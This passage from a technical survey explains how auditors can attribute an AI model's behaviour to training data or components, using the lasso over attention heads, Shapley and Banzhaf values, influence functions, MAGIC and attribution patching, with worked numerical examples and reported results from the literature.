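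Whole attention heads are a more manageable unit. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zeroed random sets of heads in six Llama and Qwen models and used the lasso to find the heads that a task depends on. They assume that only a few heads matter and that the effects of those heads roughly add up, and they treat interactions as noise. These assumptions let the search use very few evaluations. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, 100 evaluations were enough to find five heads whose removal lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems by 48 percentage points. Testing every head separately took 1,024 evaluations and gave about the same drop. A greedy search, which removes the most damaging head and then tests all the others again, took 5,120 evaluations and gave a drop of 55 points.

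The list of heads was less reliable than the size of the drop might suggest. With 100 evaluations, the lasso found on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when tested separately, and one of the top two. With 300 evaluations, it found about half of the five and two thirds of the top two. Bair and colleagues point out that two heads account for most of the damage and that the others' ranking is mostly noise. Their point is fair if the aim is to find something whose removal disables a capability, but it also means that a head's absence from the list is very weak evidence that the head plays no part.

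The results on hazardous knowledge are the most relevant to a safety audit. The benchmark was a multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and none of the methods tried on Llama 3.1 8B found heads whose removal lowered the score much. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head cut the score to the level of guessing. But the score on a general-knowledge test in the same format also fell to that level, so the head probably helps the model answer multiple-choice questions. An auditor who tested only the hazardous questions could easily have reported that the dangerous knowledge was stored in one head.

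*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a lasso with a surrogate that includes interaction terms as the number of samples grows. The units were mostly parts of a model's input, such as the words of a film review, masked at random. The lasso's predictions improved with more masks and then leveled off, while the surrogate with interaction terms kept improving. The theorem predicts this pattern, because more samples reduce the error in the scores but not the weight of the interactions. An auditor can make the same check by refitting with half of the samples. If using all of them barely improves predictions on held-out subsets, and the error is still well above the run-to-run noise, more samples won't help.

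### How many runs an audit needs

When the number of runs m is well above the number of units, the standard error of a score is approximately

τ / √(m p(1 − p)),

where τ is the standard deviation of whatever the scores don't explain, including both run-to-run noise and interactions. Suppose that τ is 5 percentage points and the auditor wants a standard error of 1 point for each of 24 data sources. This takes about 100 training runs at p = 0.5 and 280 at p = 0.9. High rates are more expensive because each source is missing from fewer runs. The scores may also be smaller. In the four-source example, the score at p = 0.9 is about a quarter of the score at p = 0.5, so estimating it with the same relative precision would take about 40 times as many runs if τ were unchanged.

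With more units than runs, the auditor has to rely on most scores being close to zero. Saunshi and colleagues note that the number of runs needed generally grows in proportion to the number of units. If only a few units matter, the lasso needs a number of runs proportional to the number of units that matter times the logarithm of the total number of units. That is why 100 evaluations could be enough for 1,024 heads. A behavior that depends slightly on each of thousands of documents doesn't meet this condition, and the lasso will tend to set many small but real contributions to zero.

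Ablations take a moderate amount of computation. COAR needed 100,000 forward passes per image on the ResNet-50, and cutting the number of ablations by a factor of five on CIFAR-10 lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65. Bair and colleagues used 100 math problems per evaluation, so 100 evaluations required 10,000 answers. For interventions on training data, a developer can fine-tune a model on a hundred subsets of a small dataset but can't pretrain a frontier model a hundred times. Many attribution methods for language models therefore replace retraining with estimates from gradients, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes. The auditor can also retrain a much smaller model on the same sources, but the scores then describe the smaller model. The auditor needs at least a few retraining runs at a larger scale before applying the scores to the deployed model.

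## Averaging over contexts with Shapley and Banzhaf values

The scores of a linear datamodel depend on the inclusion rate, which the auditor has to choose. The Shapley value avoids this choice by averaging a unit's effect over all rates from 0 to 1. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members, and researchers have since applied it to training data and to the parts of neural networks. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages the same effects with different weights.

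### Axioms and efficiency

Suppose the auditor adds the units one at a time and records how much adding each one changes the outcome. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the four-source example, exactly one source in each order completes the procedure and switches the behavior on. The sources play equivalent roles, so each one does this in a quarter of the orders and has a Shapley value of 1/4.

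Averaging over contexts, with equal total weight for each context size, gives the same number. Adding A changes nothing when no other source is present. It switches the behavior on in two of the three contexts with one other source, in one of the three with two, and not at all when the other three are present. A's Shapley value is the average of 0, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which is 1/4. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to each of the eight contexts, and A makes a difference in three of them, so its Banzhaf value is 3/8. The two weightings differ more when there are more units. For 24 units, contexts with 7 to 16 of the other 23 carry 97% of the weight in a Banzhaf value but only 42% in a Shapley value.

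Four axioms together single out the Shapley value:

- A unit that never changes the outcome gets a score of zero.
- Two units that have the same effect in every context get the same score.
- If the outcome is the sum of two measurements, each unit's score is the sum of its scores for the two.
- The scores of all the units add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total effect of having the units at all. This is the efficiency axiom.

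The Shapley and Banzhaf values both satisfy the first three axioms, so those axioms do not determine the scores up to a constant factor, contrary to what Ghorbani and Zou (2019) stated in *What is your data worth?*. An auditor who prefers the Shapley value should therefore have a reason to want scores that add up to the total, such as dividing a bill among vendors. Scores used only for ranking don't need to add up to the total, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged, as Wang and Jia (2022) point out in *Data Banzhaf*. The Shapley ranking is also not always the most useful one. In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) retrained models after deleting the input features that various methods had ranked highest. Exact Shapley values picked the most damaging deletions in only one of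 the four settings where computing them was feasible.

Efficiency constrains only the sum of the scores over all units, not the sums over smaller subsets. In the four-source example, the scores total 1, and an auditor can correctly report that each source has a quarter of the total. But the scores of A and B sum to 1/2, as do those of A and C, even though removing A and B ends the behavior and removing A and C changes nothing. Very different outcome functions can have identical Shapley values. The total also depends on the baseline, v(∅). For fine-tuning data, this is the model's behavior before fine-tuning, which is easy to interpret. For model components, it is the output of a network with everything ablated, which probably means very little.

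### Shapley values as a weighted linear fit

Shapley values are also the solution of a regression. Fix the constant b at v(∅), require the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅), and choose the scores that minimize

Σ w(S) (v(S) − v(∅) − Σᵢ aᵢ)²,

where the outer sum runs over all subsets except N and ∅, and the inner one over the units in S. Liu and colleagues describe a family of attribution methods that differ only in the weights w(S). The Shapley value corresponds to

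w(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)),

where s is the number of units in S and C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four sources, this gives a weight of 1/4 to subsets of one or three sources and 1/8 to subsets of two. KernelSHAP, a popular method for explaining individual predictions, fits this regression to a sample of subsets. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list its equivalence with the exact Shapley value among several such results that are hard to see from the methods' outputs.

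The Banzhaf value solves a simpler problem in which every subset has the same weight and b is free. Wang and Jia note that it is therefore identical to a linear datamodel with p = 0.5 and no penalty. An auditor who has fitted such a datamodel already has the Banzhaf values.

Shapley values, which researchers often recommend because they take interactions into account, do so only in the sense that interactions affect the scores. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives the example of two neurons that help a network when both are present or both are absent, and harm it when only one is present. Suppose performance is 1 in the first two cases and 0 otherwise. Each neuron's effect is then +1 with the other present and −1 with the other absent, so both have a Shapley value of zero, even though removing either one from the full network lowers performance from 1 to 0.

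### The marginal-contribution curve

Let gᵢ(t) be the expected effect of adding unit i when each other unit is present with probability t. Liu and colleagues build on a 1972 result by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who showed that the Shapley value is the area under gᵢ between t = 0 and t = 1. To see why, suppose every unit arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. The order of arrival is then random, and if unit i arrives at time t, each other unit is already present with probability t.

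The other scores are single points on the curve. The leave-one-out effect is g(1), the Banzhaf value is g(1/2), and the score from an unpenalized linear datamodel with inclusion rate p is g(p).

In the four-source example, A has an effect when B is absent, which has probability 1 − t, and C or D is present, which has probability 2t − t². The curve is therefore

g(t) = (1 − t)(2t − t²).

The expected marginal effect rises from 0 to a peak of about 0.38 near t = 0.42 and falls back to 0 at t = 1. The leave-one-out effect is 0, the Banzhaf value is 3/8, and the Shapley value is 1/4. The table shows the change in the outcome that each set of scores predicts.

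| Sources removed | True change | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −3/8 | −1/4 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | −3/4 | −1/2 |
| A and B | −1 | 0 | −3/4 | −1/2 |
| All four | −1 | 0 | −3/2 | −1 |

The Banzhaf values come closest to the true effect of removing A and B, but they are the furthest off for A and C. Across the four removals that rule out an exact additive surrogate (A and B, C and D, A and C, B and D), each method's errors add up to 2, the minimum for any additive surrogate. Choosing among the three methods therefore only shifts error among these four removals.

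For ranking, the averages are clearly better than leave-one-out effects. If the training data also include the irrelevant recipes in source E, the Shapley and Banzhaf values of E are zero, while those of the other four sources are positive. In this example, a value of zero means that a source has no effect in any context, because no source ever reduces the behavior and an average of nonnegative effects is zero only if every effect is zero. This argument fails if some units can suppress the behavior.

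### Disagreement and agreement among the scores

If v is additive, every curve is flat, so a unit's three scores are equal. If they differ by more than sampling error, the unit interacts with others, provided the auditor used the same outcome and intervention for all three. The same reasoning applies to datamodels fitted at two inclusion rates.

Agreement is much weaker evidence. When units interact only in pairs, the curve is a straight line, and the area under a straight line equals its height at the midpoint. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are then the same however strong the interactions are, as they are for the two neurons above. The leave-one-out effect gives those neurons away, since it is 1 while the other two scores are 0, but this check can fail as well. Suppose the rate of harmful answers is

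v = 1/2 + (A − C)(B − D)/2,

with each letter again standing for 1 or 0. A is complementary to B and redundant with D, and the two interactions cancel on average at every t. The same happens for the other three sources, so all four curves are flat at zero. Yet removing A and B raises the rate from 50% to 100%, and removing A and D lowers it to 0. The example is contrived, but no comparison of single-unit scores, at any inclusion rates, would reveal the problem. The auditor has to look at the outcomes of removing groups.

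### Shapley interaction indices

A Shapley interaction index gives a group of units its own score. For a pair, the auditor computes the two-unit coefficient c₁₂ with every possible set of other units present, then averages the results, giving each context size equal weight. Like the coefficient, the index is negative for redundancy and positive for complementarity. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for groups of any size. Scoring only single units gives the Shapley values, and scoring every possible group reproduces the complete expansion of v.

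For A and B, the coefficient is 0 when C and D are both absent and −1 otherwise, so the index is (0 − 1 − 1)/3 = −2/3. For A and C, it is 1 when B and D are both absent and 0 otherwise, so the index is 1/3. One common variant subtracts half the sum of a unit's pair scores from its Shapley value, so that the single and pair scores together add up to the total. Here, each source's pair scores sum to 0 (−2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3), so the single scores stay at 1/4.

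Removing A and B leaves C and D, with a predicted outcome of 1/4 + 1/4 − 2/3 = −1/6, so the predicted change is −1.17. Removing A and C leaves B and D, with a predicted outcome of 5/6 and a predicted change of −0.17. The true changes are −1 and 0, so each prediction is off by about 0.17. Shapley values alone predict −1/2 for both, which is off by 1/2 each time. The remaining errors come from interactions among three and four sources.

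However, 24 units have 276 pairs and 2,024 triples, and exact interaction indices require the outcome of every subset. Muschalik and colleagues computed exact indices for a molecule of 30 atoms with 7,693 evaluations instead of about a billion, but they relied on knowing which atoms could influence each other inside the network. Auditors of training data seldom have such knowledge. They can estimate the indices from a sample of subsets or calculate them from a fitted surrogate with interaction terms, as Heidari and colleagues do. They should say which variant of the index they used, because the variants divide higher-order interactions among the pairs differently.

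### Sampling cost and training noise

Ghorbani and Zou estimate the Shapley values of training data by adding examples in random orders, retraining after each addition, and averaging the change in performance from each example. They stop going through an order once performance is close to that of the full training set, and count the remaining changes as zero. For sets of 4 to 14 examples, where exact values could be computed, the estimates had correlations of 0.98 or higher with them. Mislabeled examples tended to have the lowest values, so people who inspected the data starting with the lowest values found them sooner than when they ranked it by leave-one-out effects.

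They also treated 22 British health centers as units, and one center had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. The ranking of the centers depended heavily on the learning algorithm. Across ten cancers, the average rank correlation was about 0.5 between logistic regression and random forests, and about 0.3 between logistic regression and a nearest-neighbor method. An auditor who calculates Shapley values on a substitute model that takes less compute should expect similar differences in ranking, unless the substitute learns in much the same way as the original.

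Sampling random orders takes many training runs. In the earlier example with 24 data sources, the 100 or so runs at p = 0.5 also give the Banzhaf values. To estimate Shapley values with the same standard error, the auditor needs about 50 orders, or 1,200 runs, even if the sources don't interact, because each change is a difference between two noisy runs. For a Banzhaf value, the auditor can subtract the average outcome of the subsets without the unit from the average outcome of those with it, so every run contributes to every score. Wang and Jia prove that, among scores that satisfy the first three axioms, only the Banzhaf value has an estimator of this form.

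To test how much training noise affects the rankings, they also estimated the values of CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seeds used in training. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. The leave-one-out and Shapley rankings were therefore almost entirely noise. Part of the Banzhaf value's advantage probably comes from its estimator, which averages the noise over many more runs per score.

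Wang and Jia support this result with a theorem that, among the same class of scores, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest worst-case error in the outcomes before two units can swap ranks. But the theorem covers only pairs of units whose average effects differ by some minimum amount at every context size, and redundant units can fail this condition. For example, source A and the recipes in source E both have zero effect when all the other sources are present, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that noise won't reverse their ranking.

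A stable ranking can also be a poor one. Wang and Jia mislabeled 10% of a set of CIFAR-10 images, then flagged the 10% with the lowest scores. About 22% of the images flagged by Banzhaf values were mislabeled, compared with 15% for Shapley values, 9% for leave-one-out effects and 10% for random guessing. On a dataset of fraudulent transactions, Shapley values did better, at 65% compared with 47% for Banzhaf values.

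### Shapley values for neurons

Sampling takes less compute when each evaluation is an ablation. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of an image classifier, replacing each ablated filter's output with its average. They used two shortcuts, which were to stop removing filters once the network had effectively stopped working and to keep sampling only the filters that might still be in the top 100. On a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000.

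Ablating the top 10 filters lowered the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while ablating 20 random filters made no difference. In a face classifier that often misjudged the gender of Black women, ablating the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for that group from 54.7% to 81.9% and slightly lowered accuracy on the original test data. As in the backdoor repair with COAR, these effects were measured by ablating the filters together.

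In a third experiment, which tested an attack using subtly altered images, ablating 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the repair could design a new attack. An auditor can therefore report that the 16 filters were necessary for the attack tested, but not that the network is now safe.

The first shortcut also changes what the scores measure. A Shapley value gives as much weight to a network with 5% of its filters as to one with 95%. If the network stops working after losing a small share of its filters, most contexts contribute nothing, and the scores mainly reflect the few where the network is nearly complete. The Banzhaf value would be worse here because it puts almost all of its weight on networks missing about half their filters.

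### Shapley values from one training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining altogether. At each training step, they consider what would have happened to the loss on a chosen test text if the model had learned from only some of the documents in that step's batch. A single step changes the model very little, so the effect is nearly additive, and a document's Shapley value for the step is approximately

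η · (gradient of the loss on the document) · (gradient of the loss on the test text),

where η is the learning rate and the second dot is an inner product. The document's total score is the sum over all the steps that included it. In an audit, the test text could be a harmful answer, and a high score would mean that learning from the document made the answer more likely. A more accurate version adds a term for interactions within the batch. The simple version takes barely longer than ordinary training, and the more accurate one about twice as long.

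The researchers applied the method to GPT-2 small, which takes about four days to train on one GPU. When a test text shared a topic with a Wikipedia article but not its wording, the method ranked the article around 145th on average among about 320,000 training texts. A measure of word overlap ranked it around 21,000th. Finding such articles is useful for audits because a harmful answer may not resemble the training texts that led to it. About 16% of the training texts had negative values, and a model trained without them needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss.

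These scores describe the run that took place and can poorly predict the effect of deleting a source. Suppose the model reads source A early in training and source B late. By the time it reaches B, it has learned the first half of the procedure, so B's documents produce small gradients and A gets most of the credit. If the developer deletes A and retrains, the model learns the same material from B. The interaction term doesn't correct this, because A and B are never in the same batch.

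The method also requires the test text before training begins, but auditors usually learn of a harmful behavior afterward. Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the scores from copies of the model, which a developer would have to save throughout training. Their efficient calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update, so the scores for these models are a further approximation.

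## Approximating removals with influence functions

In-run Shapley values replace retraining with gradients recorded during training. Influence functions also use gradients, but the usual versions need only the finished model and its training data, so an auditor can apply them after discovering a harmful behavior. They estimate how the outcome would change if one training example counted slightly less, then extrapolate to removing the example completely. Auditors estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the estimates for its members.

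### From one example to a group

Training chooses the parameters θ that minimize a weighted total of the examples' losses. Every weight is 1 at first, and removing an example means setting its weight to 0. The derivation has three steps:

1. Reweight the example. Lower the weight of example i from 1 to 1 − t. At the trained parameters, the gradient of the old total loss was zero. The gradient of the new total is −t gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the example's own loss.
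2. Linearize the change in parameters. Moving the parameters by a small amount δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The gradient returns to zero when Hδ = t gᵢ, so δ ≈ t H⁻¹gᵢ. Setting t to 1 extrapolates to full removal.
3. Linearize the outcome. A small move δ changes the outcome f by about ∇f · δ.

The estimated effect of removing example i is therefore

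∇f · H⁻¹gᵢ,

and the example's score in the additive surrogate is this number with its sign reversed.

For a group, the first step adds up the members' gradients. The other two steps are linear, so the group's estimated effect is the sum of its members' estimated effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this additivity comes from the approximation and isn't a property of retraining. When a developer retrains without a group, the group's contribution to H disappears along with its gradients, and both H and ∇f change as the parameters move. But the formula uses the full-data values of H and ∇f for every removal, however large.

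### The mean of 100 values

The error is easy to see in a model with one parameter. Suppose training finds the number θ that minimizes the sum of ½(θ − x)² over 100 values, of which 25 are 4 and 75 are 0. That number is their mean, 1. Each value contributes 1 to the curvature, so H is 100. The gradient, θ − x, is −3 for each 4 and +1 for each 0. If the outcome is θ itself, the estimated effect of removing a 4 is −0.03 and that of removing a 0 is +0.01.

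| Values removed | Actual change in the mean | Summed influences |
|---|---|---|
| One 4 | −0.0303 | −0.03 |
| Ten 4s | −0.33 | −0.30 |
| All 25 4s | −1 | −0.75 |
| All 25 4s and 50 of the 0s | −1 | −0.25 |

The estimate for a single value is off by 1%. The estimate for the 25 values together is a quarter too small, because it divides by the curvature of 100 values when only 75 remain. In the last row, the estimate is three quarters too small. The second and fourth removals also rank in opposite orders in the last two columns, so adding up influences can give the wrong ranking even for a simple mean.

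Linearizing the outcome adds a separate error, which can go the other way. Suppose the outcome is the squared error on a test value. If the test value is 4, removing the 25 fours raises the squared error from 9 to 16, an increase of 7, but the estimated increase is 4.5. If the test value is 0, the squared error falls from 1 to 0, but the estimated fall is 1.5.

In these examples, the summed influences at least have the right sign. With redundancy they can miss an effect entirely. Suppose that the outcome in the four-source example varies smoothly with the weight given to each source, following the complete expansion. It can be written as

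v = (A + B − AB)(C + D − CD),

and its slope with respect to A is (1 − B)(C + D − CD), which is zero when B has its full weight. By symmetry, all four influences are zero. Their sum predicts no change from removing A and B, the same mistake that leave-one-out effects make.

### Group effects in convex models

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) were the first to test such sums systematically on large groups, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital records, spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they selected 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group in turn. Some groups were random. To make the approximation as inaccurate as possible, they formed the others from examples that resembled each other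 or that all pushed a test prediction in the same direction.

The rank correlation between the summed influences and the actual effects was nevertheless between 0.89 and 0.99. The absolute errors were often large, and the sums usually underestimated the effects, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. This exception fits the second test value above. The correlation was also high for groups the researchers hadn't constructed. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, it was between 0.77 and 0.86 for the workers' contributions, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a worker had written didn't predict that worker's influence, so an auditor shouldn't use the size of a source instead of measuring its effect.

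Koh and colleagues explain the errors by comparing the influence estimate with a Newton step, which divides by the curvature of the remaining examples only. For the twenty-five 4s, the Newton step gives −75/75 = −1, the exact answer, because the loss is quadratic. It was also close to the actual effect on most of the real datasets. However, it requires inverting a new matrix for every group, so it doesn't produce a fixed list of scores.

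The size of the correction depends on how much of the remaining data informs the same parameters as the removed data. Suppose a model estimates one average from 100 documents on a common topic and another from 25 documents on a rare topic. Removing 20 documents on the common topic leaves 80% of them, so the actual effect is 1.25 times the estimate. Removing 20 documents on the rare topic leaves 20%, so the actual effect is five times the estimate. If the estimates were −0.4 for the common topic and −0.2 for the rare one, the actual effects would be −0.5 and −1, so the estimates would rank the two removals in the wrong order. An auditor could easily face the rare-topic situation, for example when one supplier provides most of the documents on a rare and dangerous subject.

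Koh and colleagues also construct cases in which the estimate has the wrong sign. The high correlations therefore depend on some property of the datasets and models they tested, which they don't identify. All of the models were convex, meaning that the training loss has a single minimum that retraining always reaches. Neural networks don't have this property.

### What the estimates mean for a neural network

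Developers usually stop training a neural network before the gradient reaches zero, and the Hessian may have no inverse. Researchers make it invertible by adding a constant λ to its diagonal, a step called damping. They also tend to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature. These changes make the formula computable but alter what it estimates.

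Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the discrepancy between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- The estimate describes a small move from the current parameters, while retraining starts from scratch and may end at a different minimum.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
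- If training stopped early, retraining to a minimum also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The estimate replaces a curve with a straight line.
- Software only approximates the product of the inverse matrix and the gradient.

The first three parts accounted for most of the discrepancy in all the neural networks tested. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the result of minimizing

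(1/N) Σⱼ D(new prediction on j, old prediction on j) − ε ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²,

where N is the number of training examples, D measures how far apart two predictions are, ℓᵢ is the loss on the example in question, ε is the weight taken from it, and θ̂ is the current set of parameters. In other words, the network gets worse at one example while its other predictions and its parameters stay close to what they were.

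For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation of influence estimates with the effects of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, while their correlation with the PBRF was between 0.52 and 0.99. Each correlation is imprecise because the researchers removed only 20 random images, one at a time, but the difference is large and consistent. Removing more images sharply increased the error from the straight-line approximation, so the sum of the influence estimates for a large group may be inaccurate even as an estimate of the PBRF.

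A high influence score gives an auditor evidence that the deployed model is sensitive to a document, but weaker evidence that a model trained without the document would behave differently. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, therefore treats influence as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a prediction of how the model would behave if retrained without it.

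### EK-FAC and TRAK

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates this part with a product of two smaller matrices that have two million entries in total. One matrix is for the layer's inputs and the other is for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC adds a pass over the training data to correct the scale of the curvature in each direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

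TRAK, Park and colleagues' log-odds method, compresses each example's gradient by random projection. It then applies the influence formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients and averages the results over several trained models. A simpler method ignores curvature and scores each example by the similarity between its gradient and the gradient of the outcome.

Better curvature estimates don't remove the additivity assumption. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) doesn't use the Hessian but still treats the effect of excluding examples as linear.

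In tests on neural networks, these approximations have done much worse than influence functions did on logistic regression. *MAGIC* reports a rank correlation of only 0.25 for existing methods on CIFAR-10 when a random 1% of the images is removed. On Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing, and their predicted effects were of the wrong order of magnitude. Part of the shortfall arises because the test fixes the random seed and data order and so measures effects on one particular run, whereas TRAK was designed to predict the average over runs.

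Heo and colleagues ran a test closer to an audit by removing groups of similar examples and retraining from scratch. The rank correlation for summed influences ranged from high on handwritten digits to near zero on harder datasets, and TRAK performed about as well. Adding a second-order term for interactions improved the correlation in all six settings.

### Differentiating through training

MAGIC avoids the Hessian by differentiating through the whole training run. Each training update computes new parameters from the current ones and a batch of examples. MAGIC starts with the gradient of the outcome at the final parameters and works backward through the updates. At each update, it calculates how the outcome would have changed if an example in the batch had counted slightly less, and it adds up these contributions for each example. The result is the exact derivative for that run, even if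 training did not reach a minimum.

The auditor must be able to reproduce the run, including its random seed and data order. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes to the examples' weights have predictable effects. If it isn't smooth at the start, the auditor can begin the calculation a few hundred steps later, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned before that point.

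MAGIC raised the correlation on CIFAR-10 from 0.25 to 0.96 when a random 1% of the images was removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten random seeds and also tested removing 5% of the images. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch to do arithmetic. The table gives the rank correlations between the summed scores and the results of retraining.

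| Model | Part of training covered | Share removed at random | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, CIFAR-10 | Full run | 1% | 0.91 | Chen and colleagues |
| Same | Full run | 5% | 0.78 | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-2-style model, 92 million parameters | Fine-tuning | 1% or 5% | Above 0.99 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning | 1% | 0.97 | *MAGIC* |
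| GPT-2-style model, 86 million parameters | Short stretches, large batches | 1% | 0.90 to 0.99 | Lee and colleagues |

These are excellent results for small, random removals. The size of the removal matters because MAGIC calculates the exact slope at the full training set and then extrapolates in a straight line. Its accuracy declined further when 20% of the data was removed. Other studies remove much more. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), each test subset omits half of the training blocks. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the data was removed.

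Random removals also rarely test redundancy, because removing a random 1% of the data almost never deletes every copy of a duplicated document. Exact derivatives can miss redundancy too, as in the four-source example.

One calculation with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. An auditor who wants the average margin over many prompts needs only one calculation. Chen and colleagues note that because differentiation is linear, a single backward pass can score a weighted combination of outcomes. Scoring each prompt separately takes much more compute. For 500 test images, their best approximation from 100 backward passes had a correlation of 0.45 after a 1% removal, compared with 0.91 for the full 500 passes. The outcome must also be differentiable, which rules out a rate of harmful answers counted by a judge model.

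### Evidence from language models

Pretraining is harder to attribute than fine-tuning, which is short and starts from a model that already works. Lee and colleagues tried to attribute a full pretraining run of 30,518 steps in the 86-million-parameter model. As they worked backward, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10^50. Almost 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth made every score finite, but the correlation with retraining was only 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained models, too few to distinguish it from zero or to rule out a moderate correlation.

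Over shorter stretches of training, the scores were much more accurate. In a larger model with 152 million parameters, four stretches of 100 steps gave median correlations of at least 0.86. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when the stretch was extended to 400 steps, but the batch size also changed. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion about related methods that approximate the training run. The largest errors came from ignoring details of the training setup, such as the AdamW optimizer, but another source of error depended on the learning rate and the number of steps.

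Even accurate scores may apply only to one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09. Such scores may be acceptable for explaining one deployed model, but they are a poor guide to what the developer should delete before training the next one.

Patterns for whole categories of data were more stable, though summed scores could still mislead. Worked arithmetic examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was near zero, so the sum gives little sign that the category matters. Yet when the researchers removed the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size. This wasn't a direct test of the sums because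 the stretch was longer, but a developer who deleted a category would usually affect more than 100 steps too.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) objected that researchers had focused on computing influence efficiently and had seldom checked whether the results were useful. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled check by training pairs of GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. This let them verify that the full model had learned the property from those sentences before they tested whether influence functions could find them. On average, the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property, and the results varied with the model, method and property. An auditor can therefore use the scores to decide which documents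 to read first, but shouldn't assume that a high-scoring document contains the dangerous material.

The choice of method can also change the list. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on fine-tuned language models with up to eight billion parameters. Rankings based on gradient similarity were almost uncorrelated with rankings that also used the Hessian. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. The written audit plan should therefore also name the method, the damping and the planned retraining checks.

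### Attribution patching

The same first-order step can approximate the ablation of a model component, a technique known as attribution patching. If a is a component's activation and a′ is the value that would replace it, the estimated effect on the outcome f is

(a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a.

The estimated effect of removing a component is the change in its activation multiplied by the slope of the outcome with respect to that activation in the unmodified run. One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for every component on a prompt, so an auditor can screen all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B without ablating each one. The estimate for removing several components is the sum of their individual estimates, because all the slopes come from the same unmodified run.

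The method can miss saturated components, whose removal matters even though a small change to them does not. For example, if the two earlier units that each add 3 to a baseline margin of 0 are attention heads, the probability of complying with both present is 0.998, and its slope with respect to the margin is only 0.0025.

| Heads ablated | Actual change in probability | Estimate from the slope |
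|---|---|---|
| One | −0.045 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.50 | −0.015 |

Using the margin as the outcome would make these estimates exact, but it wouldn't prevent saturation inside the network. An attention head divides its attention among tokens with a function of the same form. If two earlier components each add 3 to one token's score relative to its only competitor, that token gets 99.8% of the attention, and the slope-based estimate is again only about 3% of the effect of removing both. Some neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, and their slope is then zero too. If a component keeps such a neuron switched off, the estimate includes no effect through that neuron, even if removing the component would switch it on.

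Averaging the slope at several points between a and a′ partly fixes this. With enough points, the average gives the exact effect of replacing one component while the others respond normally, but it takes more passes. Like ablating one head at a time, it still won't identify two redundant heads. An auditor should therefore measure the effect of ablating the highest-ranked components together, then do the same for groups of components with low estimates, since saturated components are likely to be among them.

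## Checking for interactions among training examples

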